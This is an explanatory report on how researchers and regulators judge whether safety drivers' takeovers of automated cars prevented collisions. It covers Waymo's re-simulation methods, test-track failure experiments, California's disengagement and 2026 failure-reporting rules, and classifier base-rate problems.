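Eight of Google's simulated contacts came from about 53,000 miles in 2014 and five from about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the rate fell from one per 6,600 miles to one per 74,000. Meanwhile, takeovers for safety rose from about 4.4 a month to 5.8 in the last five months, possibly because the cars drove more each month in 2015 than in 2014. Drivers were also told to take over if anything dangerous was happening on the road, even if the car was handling it well. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of how often the software would have crashed.

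Google separately reported 272 cases in which the software detected a possible fault in itself or the hardware and handed control to the driver. Re-simulation is less useful for these cases because running the same software on a working computer won't reproduce a sensor or computer failure unless engineers simulate the failure too.

Robohub describes the 13 simulated contacts as events that would have been accidents without a driver. Schwall and colleagues are more careful about their own results, noting that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if, for example, the other driver had been distracted.

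### Why Waymo's 2023 data contain no simulated contacts

Waymo's next large set of crash data, published in 2023, covers its first million miles with no operator on board. Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, explain that all 20 contacts in it really happened. There were no takeovers to re-simulate because nobody was in the car to take over. Waymo still uses re-simulation to judge new software before release, when that version has no driverless record. It expects to rely on simulation less as driverless miles accumulate.

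We can use the driverless miles as a rough check on the earlier simulations. The 2019 data imply that unsupervised cars would have had about 7.5 contacts per million miles, but the driverless cars had 20. Favaro and colleagues note that none of the 20 was related to an intersection, whereas about a third of the earlier contacts were of the angled type typical of intersections.

So the 2019 results would have been a poor forecast of both the number and the type of contacts. The simulations may still have been right, because Waymo was using newer software and had begun operating in California as well as Arizona. But the two sets of results don't agree, so they don't provide the good evidence for the method that agreement would have.

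### When the recording no longer matches the simulated car

As soon as the simulated car does something different from the real one, it is in a place where the sensors never were. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when the operator brakes at 4 m/s², and the software would have held its speed. After $t$ seconds, the simulated car is ahead of the real one by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times t^2 = 2t^2 \text{ metres}.$$

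The difference is half a metre after half a second, 2 metres after one second and 18 metres after three. By then, a van in the recorded camera images appears 18 metres farther away than it would from the simulated car. If the software uses those images without correction, it may brake too late.

A developer can correct part of this error. The recording shows where the van was on the road, so the simulator can calculate its distance from the simulated car. But the simulator can't easily reconstruct a view that the real car never had. In two of Waymo's five most severe simulated collisions, something blocked the view between the cars beforehand, so when the software could first have detected the other vehicle may depend on the simulated car's exact position. Schwall and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

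Small errors can also build up in a *closed-loop* test, where the software's steering and braking change what the sensors detect next. In an *open-loop* test, the software receives the recorded images whatever it does. *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four driving models both ways on the same 14 scenes, with other traffic repeating its recorded movements. All four got lower overall scores in closed loop. The best model's score fell from 69.5 to 61.3 out of 100, on a scale that combines safety, progress and comfort. Slight inconsistencies between one plan and the next accumulated, and some cars left the drivable area.

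However, the number of collisions hardly changed. One model had one more at-fault collision in closed loop than in open loop, one had one fewer, and the other two had the same number. Jiang and colleagues give a good reason to prefer closed-loop tests, but 14 scenes are too few to show how often an open-loop test would misjudge whether a takeover was needed.

Restoring the starting conditions is also difficult, even when the original drive was itself a simulation. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) wanted to compare 13 courses of action from the same moment in the driving simulator CARLA. They replayed each route from the beginning with the same settings, then changed what the car did for 2.5 seconds. Because the replays may not have reached exactly the same state, they call the runs "matched" and don't claim to have measured exact causal effects. They kept 7,878 of 24,116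 attempts after checking how closely the replays matched and whether the data were complete.

A real takeover is harder to reproduce because the simulation must restore the software's internal state. If the software was halfway through a one-second delay before braking, as Uber's 2018 software could have been, the simulation has to start halfway through that delay. Otherwise the simulated car will brake half a second later than the real one would have.

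### Why one predicted reaction isn't enough

Suppose an automated car and a car 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. The automated car brakes hard to a stop, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. Each second of delay uses up 15 metres of the gap, so she hits the car ahead if she takes more than one second to respond.

If one real driver in five takes longer than a second to respond, about 20 of 100 such cases would have ended in a collision. A model that always responds in 0.9 seconds predicts no collisions, while one that always responds in 1.1 seconds predicts 100. Schwall and colleagues used a single response for simplicity and transparency. They acknowledge that differences between drivers can decide the outcome, and suggest giving each event a probability as a possible improvement.

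Only two of Waymo's 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, although real drivers hit its cars from behind 14 times. The single response may be one reason, because the simulated drivers may have braked more reliably than real ones. Another possible reason is that operators rarely took over when doing so would prevent a rear-end collision. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

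*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) shows how much the choice of model can affect the result. The researchers simulated a car braking in front of another driver, whom they represented with a standard formula for following traffic. With the formula's default settings, the simulated driver kept such a large gap that the cars never collided. They then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive to get a more realistic range. A developer who used the default settings might conclude that no takeover ever prevented a rear-end collision.

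Waymo's procedure also has a bias towards finding no contact. It uses the human model only when the simulated car overlaps with somebody's recorded path, so the model can remove a predicted collision but can't add one. Suppose an operator brakes for an oncoming car that is waiting to turn left, and the other driver responds by turning quickly. In the simulation, the Waymo keeps its speed, but the other car has already cleared the lane by the time the Waymo arrives. There is no overlap, so the analysis ends. If the operator hadn't braked, the other driver might have turned more hesitantly and been hit.

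### When reacting makes the danger disappear

Letting every simulated road user react from the start can remove the hazard that caused the takeover. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, ran into this problem while studying 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi testing in Beijing and Guangzhou. In some of them, a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across a junction in front of the car. A simulated cyclist who repeats his recorded path can't respond when the car does something new, but one controlled by a standard behaviour model will probably give way, and then the emergency won't happen.

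The researchers combined the two approaches to train driving software. In some runs, the cyclist repeated the dangerous movement and reacted only afterwards. In others, he could react from the moment the dangerous movement began. Software trained this way passed 82% of the tests with a cyclist or pedestrian, compared with 55% for software trained on plain replay. The tests measured whether the car got through without colliding or getting stuck. They weren't designed to show how many of the original takeovers were needed.

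Zhou and colleagues also tried to identify casual takeovers, in which the driver had no particular reason to act. They trained a model on past driving to predict where nearby road users would go. If nobody did anything that was very unlikely under the model, they labelled the takeover casual. They tested the method on 2,400 moments of normal driving, which they treated as casual takeovers, and it labelled 92.5% of them correctly. The test doesn't show how the method would label a takeover that a real driver makes for no good reason just as somebody nearby does something unusual, which may happen.

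Another test used 600 takeovers in which the driver stopped for rubbish in the road that the car's perception system had missed. The method classified 568 of them as unrelated to the planning software. The classification is useful to engineers who want to improve the planner, but these takeovers may still prevent collisions.

The best moment to start the simulation also depends on its purpose. When Zhou and colleagues started their training runs at the moment of takeover, the software hardly improved, because its mistake had usually come earlier. An engineer who wants to fix the mistake should start the simulation before the mistake occurs. But a simulation meant to test whether the takeover was needed has to start at the takeover, so that everything before that point stays the same.

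*CounterScene* (2026) takes recordings that ended safely and changes one other driver's behaviour. In one scene, a vehicle joining from a side road had given way to the automated car. When *CounterScene* removed the joining vehicle's safety margin, the two collided. This shows that a crash was possible, but not how likely it was. A developer could use the same technique to find which person's behaviour decides whether a takeover was needed, and then look for evidence of how often people behave that way.

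### Rebuilding the scene from recordings

Outsiders can't repeat Waymo's simulations because they would need its driving software, its recordings and its models of human behaviour, which Waymo describes as proprietary. Waymo invites other researchers to draw their own conclusions from the mileages, event counts and descriptions in the paper. Researchers can use these to argue about who was at fault in an event, but not to check whether the simulated collision would have happened. They also can't examine the many takeovers for which Waymo predicted no contact.

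Recent academic work offers a partial alternative called 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs that together reproduce the recorded images. A computer can then draw the scene from places where the camera never was, which helps when the simulated car's position differs from the recorded one. The results are less reliable for surfaces the camera never recorded, such as the far side of another vehicle.

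Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, tested how much these drawing errors affect driving. They rebuilt nine scenes from Waymo's public recordings and ran the same driving software in each. Another car either cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the automated car. They ran 54 trials with each method of drawing the other car, keeping its movements and dimensions the same.

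With a common method that builds the other car only from the recorded views, 12 of the 54 runs were free of collisions. With the researchers' method, which generates the whole car from a single image, including the sides the camera missed, 34 runs were collision-free. The difference was 41 percentage points (95% confidence interval 26 to 56).

If each of these runs were a re-simulated takeover, an analyst would judge 42 takeovers necessary with the common method and only 20 with the new one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that poor drawing can cause collisions that look like failures of the driving software. Their method makes the cars look more realistic, but they didn't compare the simulated drives with real ones, so we don't know whether 20 is the right number either. They also removed all other moving traffic, which makes the scenes simpler than those in many real takeovers.

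### Checking a simulation against a real drive

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated drives with real ones. They drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich. Software steered the car using the camera images, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in simulation from their recordings and let the same software drive there.

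The real car completed the route in all three runs, and so did the simulated car when it received images drawn with Gaussian splatting. With ordinary CARLA graphics, the simulated car failed every time after 20% to 23% of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting a parked car. An analyst using the ordinary graphics would have wrongly concluded that a person needed to take over the real car.

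Even the better simulation didn't follow the real path very closely. The car was outside the corridor of the real drives at 67% of the recorded points, by an average of 0.49 metres at those points. An error of this size may not matter on an empty street, but it would in a close case. The rebuilt street also had no moving traffic, so the experiment didn't test how other road users would react.

Because the real car never failed, the test also can't show whether the simulation would reproduce a real failure. A simulation that made every drive end safely would have got the same result. Jannussi and colleagues have published their code, recording and driving software, so other researchers can repeat and extend the experiment.

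A stronger test would use conflicts in which nobody took over. The developer already knows how these ended, so it can start the simulation a few seconds earlier and check whether the simulation predicts the actual outcome. The sample should include both collisions and near misses. Waymo's driverless cars can provide such cases, but Schwall and colleagues report no such test.

The simulation has to be very accurate when needed takeovers are rare. If Waymo re-simulated 29,000 disengagements and wrongly predicted a contact in one of every thousand, it would get 29 false contacts, as many as it reported in total. Waymo analysed each predicted contact to grade its severity, which should have exposed obvious mistakes. If the simulation wrongly predicts no contact, the mistake is harder to find, because the case is one among tens of thousands and nothing in its result would prompt a review.

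## Experiments in which the system is made to fail

In a simulator or on a test track, researchers can program an automated car to hit something unless the participant acts. They then don't have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the takeover, because they decided it in advance. If the participant takes over and the car misses the obstacle, the takeover prevented a collision.

In the notation used earlier, $P(y_{x'})$ is the share of conflicts that would have ended safely with no takeovers. Here it is zero by design, so every safe outcome must involve a takeover. $P(y)$ therefore equals $P(x,y)$, and the lower limit on PN is

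$$\frac{P(y)-0}{P(x,y)} = 1.$$

These experiments can measure $p$, the fraction of would-be collisions that a supervisor prevents, because the researchers know how many collisions they planned. We can't use them to estimate how many takeovers on the road are needed, since the researchers designed every failure to require one.

### A motorcyclist in the car's path

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each driver wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and moved into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. The drivers could steer but had no brake or accelerator.

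Each participant made eight automated drives, and the car failed once in every drive. It followed a pre-recorded path that crossed a motorcyclist's, as if it hadn't detected him, and gave no warning. A second motorcyclist rode along the same road without conflict. The researchers varied the position of the endangered motorcyclist so that participants couldn't learn where the failure would happen.

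The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel all the time, and the driver corrects the automation by pushing against it. Under *traded control*, the automation steers alone until the driver applies more than 0.2 N m of torque, a light pull. It then gives up the steering and gradually takes it back once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for a second. Each participant drove four times with each design, in random order.

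With traded control, drivers reacted to the failure 1.33 standard deviations later. Their lowest time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations shorter, so they came closer to hitting the motorcyclist. They also took over less often and pulled harder on the wheel when they did.

Part of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. A reaction began when the driver's torque opposed the automation's under shared control, and when the driver gained control of the steering under traded control. The researchers also counted takeovers differently in the two designs, and did so over the whole drive, so the totals include takeovers unrelated to the endangered motorcyclist. The difference in TTC is better evidence that shared control helped, because they calculated TTC the same way for both designs.

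George and colleagues don't report how many drivers hit the motorcyclist, so their results don't give a value for $p$. They have published the data from their 192 automated drives, so someone else may be able to calculate it.

After each drive, participants rated statements about control and responsibility from 1 to 10. They tended to feel more in control with shared control, and felt that they understood the car better and were working with it. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for making many of them. Participants felt about equally responsible under both designs, and those who took over more often didn't feel more responsible. One participant felt less responsible when they realised that the car could complete a manoeuvre without help, and when the wheel seemed to force certain moves under shared control.

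Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. If so, a driver's sense of control is poor evidence that she reacted promptly.

### Drivers who watched the car hit something

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three experiments with real cars on a Swedish test track. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each participant's car followed another for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, and its automation drove almost perfectly. The car ahead then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could glimpse the obstacle from a bend more than ten seconds beforehand, but the car ahead then hid it until about three seconds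 before impact.

In the first experiment, the automated car braked by itself two seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. At 70 km/h it had 39 metres left and needed about 34 to stop, so nobody had to take over. In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver. Of the 76 drivers who had to act, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle.

| Preparation | Obstacle | Drivers | Collisions |
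|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, attention reminders | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training, attention reminders | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training, attention reminders | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| As above, with hands on the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| As above, with hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

The classroom training covered this kind of failure, including a scenario in which the car doesn't detect an obstacle in the road and the driver has to brake or steer. More than a quarter of the trained drivers still crashed. Crashes were no less common among drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel (nine of 30) than among those without that requirement (seven of 30). The groups are too small to show whether any of these differences is real.

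*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examines video of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half hour.

Many of the 21 drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. All 21 reported high trust in its ability to do so, while none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust had crashed. However, drivers gave these ratings after the event. A driver who did nothing to prevent a collision may say she trusted the car because that explains her inaction, so trust may predict crashes less well than these figures suggest.

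### Late takeovers and missing ones

Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 10 never steered, and seven of those never touched the wheel. The other 11 steered too late. None of the 21 braked. Of all the drivers who needed to take over, 13% didn't and 14% did so too late.

A log of takeovers would overstate how often these drivers prevented a collision. It would contain 66 takeovers, 55 of them followed by no collision, a success rate of 83%. It would omit the 10 drivers who did nothing, and when they are counted, the drivers prevented 72% of the collisions. Estimates of $p$ from road data therefore have to include crashes in which nobody took over.

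UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator study, led by Camila Correa-Julian of UCLA, in which 72 people supervised a Level 3 system. Drivers who got a timely warning had a 6% probability of colliding, compared with up to 52% for those who got none. "Up to" suggests that the 52% comes from the worst conditions without a warning. Heavy traffic also made takeovers harder, often by more than the warnings helped, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the warnings. The full report is still a review draft, and the summary doesn't separate drivers who acted too late from those who didn't act.

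A success rate measured with warnings is therefore a poor guide to silent failures, in which the driver has to notice the problem herself. Some drivers respond slowly even with a warning. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers that the car requests. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to begin steering or braking. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and in most studies a minority of drivers took much longer than the average. On the Volvo track, a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond after the obstacle reappeared would have had almost no time left to steer.

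### Whether needed takeovers look different

If drivers brake and steer differently when a takeover is needed, an analyst could look for that pattern in road data. In the test-track recordings, which cover one situation, all 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle had begun steering with at least a second to spare, and only six braked. An analyst who assumed that needed takeovers involve hard braking would have missed the 49 drivers who did not brake.

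The drivers had good reason to steer. The deceleration needed to stop before hitting a stationary obstacle is the car's speed divided by twice the time to collision (TTC). At 70 km/h, that is about 3.2 m/s² with three seconds left. The typical low-trust driver began steering with 1.9 seconds left, when stopping would have required 5.1 m/s², and the typical high-trust driver with 1.1 seconds left, when it would have required 8.8 m/s². By then braking alone could hardly have prevented a collision, but the next lane was empty. Drivers might have braked more if there had been oncoming traffic. In Wang and Zhou's road recordings, where cars were closing on a vehicle ahead, most drivers who disengaged the system braked first.

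We also need to know what unneeded takeovers look like. In the first Volvo experiment, the car would have stopped by itself, but six of the 30 drivers steered anyway, and two of them also braked. Only one of the six acted before the car began braking. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers had given this group different instructions, including to keep their hands off the wheel. Two of the six didn't know afterwards that they had steered, which is another reason not to rely on a driver's account alone.

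None of these experiments compares how drivers brake and steer in needed and precautionary takeovers under the same conditions. Louw (2016) put 75 drivers through both critical and non-critical events, but the main results concern where they looked and whether they crashed. George and colleagues' public data may allow a partial comparison of steering near the endangered motorcyclist with steering near the other one, but not of braking, because the drivers had no pedals.

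There is also reason to doubt that a driver's first movement of the wheel or pedal can show whether a takeover was needed. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) included events in which a pedestrian approached the road and became a hazard, and matching events in which the pedestrian approached but did not become one. The two versions looked the same, including the pedestrian's walking speed, until the pedestrian reached the edge of the road. A careful driver who brakes before that point cannot tell which version she is in, so she should brake the same way in both.

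The driver's later actions may differ, for example if she releases the brake when the pedestrian stops. We could infer from this what the pedestrian did, but not whether the takeover was needed, because the system might have been about to brake whether or not the pedestrian stopped.

Late takeovers may be easier to classify, but the type of hazard also affects how drivers respond. In a simulator study, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), each participant took over for both a pedestrian and a stationary crash scene, with no other task, during a conversation and during a memory task. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian, and quicker and steadier ones for the crash scene. The type of hazard affected the takeovers more than the distraction did. A classifier trained on crash scenes might therefore mislabel a needed takeover for a pedestrian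 because it looks different.

If few takeovers are needed, even a good classifier could flag mostly unneeded ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one takeover in 100 is needed, and that a pattern appears in 90% of needed takeovers and 10% of unneeded ones. In 10,000 takeovers, a classifier using this pattern would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 8% of the flagged takeovers would be needed. The flags could help an engineer choose which recordings to review first, but they couldn't establish whether a particular takeover prevented a collision.

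The system's behavior up to the moment the driver acted is probably more informative. In the third Volvo experiment, more than half the drivers had not begun steering with two seconds left, when the car in the first experiment started to brake. If an investigator knows that a working system would have braked by then, and sees from the log that this one had not, a takeover half a second later was very probably needed. That conclusion depends on how the system works and would be the same whichever way the driver steered.

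### From planned failures to failures on the road

Participants in an experiment may be more ready for a failure than drivers on the road. George and colleagues told their participants that the system might cause collisions, and then made it fail in every automated drive. In a simulator study of 16 people by DeGuzman (2019), drivers trained to recognise predictable failures put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it wasn't. Failures were rarer in the Volvo experiments. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane, and six of the 16 drivers didn't correct it. Five drivers hit the bag 15 minutes later, so one warning sign may not have been enough to keep drivers alert.

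Participants may also take more risks than they would on the road. Some of those who hit the bag said that the test was controlled and a collision probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two said they had decided not to intervene. These drivers might well have intervened on a public road, which would make 28% too high. But 28% could also be too low, because a customer whose car has driven well for a year may trust it more than someone who has used it for half an hour. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

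The rate also depends on which failure the researchers choose. In the Volvo experiments the car did not respond to the obstacle, but a real system may brake late or too gently, which could alert the driver or reassure her. In a simulator study by de Winter and Stanton, people responded quickly to conspicuous events such as a pedestrian crossing the road, but often failed to react to an automation failure when the car was moving slowly.

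An estimate of how many collisions drivers prevent on the road depends heavily on the value of $p$. The Volvo drivers prevented 55 collisions and failed to prevent 21, or about 2.6 prevented for each crash. If a supervised fleet had 10 crashes caused by its software, the same ratio would imply 26 prevented collisions. But if drivers catch 95% of failures, 10 crashes imply 190 prevented collisions, and if they catch half, only 10. The small number of Volvo drivers alone makes anything from about 16 to 43 prevented collisions plausible. A realistic estimate would need a value of $p$ for the failures that the fleet's drivers face, and researchers who plan the failures in an experiment can't know which kinds those are or how often each occurs.

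## Counting takeovers and crashes across fleets

Records from the road could show which failures supervisors encounter and how often. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test automated cars to report when people take control. The latest annual reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

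### What California counted until 2026

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required a company to report a disengagement when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The report included the type of road, who ended the automated driving, a plain-language description of the facts, and each vehicle's monthly mileage.

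A takeover described as "required" for safe operation may not have been needed to prevent a collision. The company decided what safety required, and it didn't have to explain how it decided or say whether it thought a collision would have followed without the takeover.

In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) note that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the cases in which nothing bad followed. Its total was therefore closer to a count of needed takeovers, according to its own simulations, while another company might report every takeover made because a driver felt uneasy. Two companies with equally good cars could file very different numbers, and the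 California DMV warns that the reports aren't designed for comparing companies.

The reports also cover only the testing of systems at Level 3 and above. They have never included takeovers by Tesla owners using FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, or services that run under a deployment permit.

### What the 2026 rules count

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules that end disengagement reporting. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the nation. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Some companies did report such takeovers, but the text of the old rule covered a narrower set. The industry had opposed expanding the reports, and commenters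 had asked for a measure limited to failures.

Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines this as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave out a failure because a simulation predicted no harm.

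Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Makers of Level 3 cars already in customers' hands report quarterly, and their first reports were due by September 30. The form, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has fields for the date, time, place and one or more of nine causes, such as a software issue or the actions of other road users, but not for whether the takeover prevented a collision.

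| What happens | Old rule | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the operator takes over | Reportable | Reportable |
| The software misjudges a cyclist's path and the operator brakes | Reportable if the company thinks safety required it | Reportable if the company considers the misjudgement a malfunction |
| The operator takes over out of caution while the software is already slowing | Not reportable on a strict reading, though some companies filed such cases | Not reportable |
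| The software brakes hard and nobody takes over | Not reportable | Reportable as a braking event, above certain thresholds |

The cyclist example could matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues summarise a study that attributed 69% of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 to "insufficiencies", such as missing an object or predicting its path wrongly, and 14% to faults, where a report clearly said that software, hardware or something else had broken. If companies apply "malfunction" only to faults, most takeovers like those of 2021 will go unrecorded, including some that prevented collisions. The phrase about degraded performance supports a broader reading, but companies will apply the term themselves.

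The new braking reports record how often the system got out of a dangerous situation by itself, which takeover counts have always missed. A company must report when its system slows a car by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. It must also give the distance to the object and the closing speed when the braking was triggered, which are enough to calculate the required deceleration. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, for example, the required deceleration is 3.3 m/s², so a system that braked at 6 m/s² either braked harder than necessary or predicted that the gap would close faster.

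An early takeover can keep an event out of these reports, because the operator's braking doesn't count as the system's. A company whose operators take over early may therefore report fewer hard-braking events than one whose operators wait, even if both use the same software.

The most useful evidence is available only if the California DMV asks for it. For any reported failure, the DMV can require up to 30 seconds of data from before the event, including camera footage with tracked objects and the system's braking and steering commands. An investigator could use these data to see whether the car had already begun to respond when the operator took over.

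### Who ended the automated driving in 2022 and 2023

Khan and colleagues analysed all 14,778 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. A person initiated 89% of them in 2022 and 84% in 2023, or 86% on average. Some of these drivers acted out of caution, since they were instructed to disengage if they had any doubt. The researchers don't say how many, and they couldn't have determined this from the reports.

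Apple submitted 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so the 86% average mostly reflects one company's cars and its instructions to drivers. It shouldn't be read as a measure of how often people rescue automated cars.

Most reports also reused the description from another report. The 14,778 reports contained 542 distinct descriptions, so companies used each one 27 times on average. If a company describes hundreds of takeovers in the same words, readers can't tell which ones involved, for example, a pedestrian two metres away.

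The three researchers grouped the descriptions by which part of the driving had gone wrong. Wrong predictions of what other road users would do accounted for about 24% of reports, planning for 21%, and perception and general system problems for 17% each. Only 1% had a cause mainly outside the driving system, such as an illegal manoeuvre by another driver. But Waymo blamed other people at least partly for nearly all of its actual and simulated contacts. Both explanations can apply to the same event. If a driver cuts in illegally and the software fails to predict it, a company that wants to improve its software would record the failed prediction.

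These percentages depend on which companies file reports. Bosch reported for the first time in 2023 and supplied 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions. Most of Bosch's descriptions concerned vehicle control, and the share of all distinct descriptions that did so rose from 11% to 28%. The increase reflects a change in who was testing, so it is weak evidence about whether automated cars had become worse at steering and braking.

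Earlier filings have the same weakness on a larger scale. Khan and colleagues describe a study covering September 2014 to November 2018, when companies reported 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in 3.7 million miles, or about 1,300 disengagements per crash. But two companies filed about 147,000 of those disengagements, and they described every one that a person initiated as "operator takeover". The researchers removed these, along with planned tests and other unsuitable cases, which left 5,731 disengagements. People had initiated 75% of those.

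### Studies that recorded why people intervened

Researchers who run their own tests have the logs, so they can examine each event. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides in a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software, made over four days in September 2025 on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km. The van covered 236 km in automated mode, and people took control 30 times, or about once every 8 km.

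An expert annotator reviewed the recordings afterwards and put each takeover in one of five categories:

- a critical safety failure, in which an accident was highly probable without the takeover;
- a precautionary takeover, in which the system was misbehaving but would probably have recovered;
- a traffic violation with no immediate danger;
- a deadlock, in which the car had stopped safely and couldn't continue;
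- a false positive, in which the system was driving safely and legally.

This scheme is better than either California's old one or its new one because it requires a judgment about what would have happened without the takeover. However, a person made that judgment from the logs, and no one re-simulated the events to test it.

The annotator attributed six of the 30 takeovers (20%) to over-cautious drivers. With so few events, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. In five of the other 24, a remote operator stepped in to free a car from a deadlock, so at most 19 of the 30 takeovers could have prevented a collision.

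The case is strong for some of the 19. Twice, the connection between the software and the vehicle failed while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. Without that connection, the software couldn't have corrected the steering a moment later. The annotator's verdict is less certain where the software failed to detect a bus, because it might still have detected the bus in time.

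Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied an unusual case in which the supervised driver was a person. In Las Vegas, 25 trainees at the German company Vay drove cars by remote control for a total of 14,292 km, while a safety driver in the car could take over. The researchers used video to sort 183 takeovers into categories such as braking too late for a sign, drifting out of the lane and reacting too late to other road users or obstacles.

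We can't use this study to calculate the share of takeovers that were unneeded, because the researchers kept only takeovers in which the safety driver "appropriately assumed control" after a mistake by the trainee. They left out takeovers caused by other road users or technical faults. Hans works for Vay, so the company's staff helped decide which takeovers were appropriate.

The number of takeovers per 100 km fell sharply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy plausibly interpret this as learning, but safety drivers may also have given experienced trainees more room before stepping in, which would have reduced takeovers even if the trainees hadn't improved. Similarly, when an automated car's takeover rate falls after a software update, its operators may simply have come to trust it.

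Vay's trainees also told the safety driver what they were about to do. If a trainee said she was stopping for the red light, the safety driver could wait a little longer before taking over. Few supervisors of automated cars know as much about what the car is about to do.

| Events studied | Who judged them | What they found about need |
|---|---|---|
| 14,778 Californian reports, 2022–2023 | Companies wrote the descriptions; Khan and colleagues grouped them | Some takeovers were cautionary, with no count |
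| 30 takeovers from open-source software | Seegert and colleagues' expert annotator, from logs | 20% unnecessary; at most 63% needed to avoid a collision |
| 183 takeovers from remote drivers | Hans and Adamy, from video | No share, because they kept only appropriate takeovers |
| 69 safety takeovers at Google, 2014–2015 | Google's simulator | 19% would have led to a contact |

The 63% and the 19% are compatible because the first is an upper limit for a research prototype that needed help every few kilometres, and the second comes from a simulation of a much more mature system. Neither figure measures the share of a Tesla owner's takeovers that are needed.

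### Why a good classifier still flags mostly unneeded takeovers

A company with a million takeovers on file can't have an expert read each log, so it might train a classifier to pick out the needed ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one takeover in 1,000 is needed, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. One in 1,000 isn't far-fetched, since Waymo's simulations predicted a contact in fewer than that. For 100,000 takeovers, the result is:

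| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged takeovers were needed, or about 1.9%. The share was higher for the steering-and-braking classifier, at 8%, even though that classifier makes more mistakes, because needed takeovers are ten times rarer here. For half the flagged takeovers to be needed, this classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 unneeded takeovers.

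Reviewers who read only the flagged logs would still find 95 of the 100 needed takeovers while reading a twentieth of the total.

Adding a second method still leaves many false positives. If two methods are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, about 27% of the takeovers that both flag are needed. In practice, the two methods may well make the same mistakes, which would lower that share. For example, a path prediction and a re-simulation that start from the same faulty radar track will probably both be wrong.

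Starting with a set that has a higher share of needed takeovers helps more. If 19% were needed, as in Google's safety takeovers, the same classifier's flags are correct about 82% of the time. This is a good argument for recording the operator's reason at the time, even if operators are often mistaken, because filtering by reason removes thousands of routine takeovers before the classifier runs.

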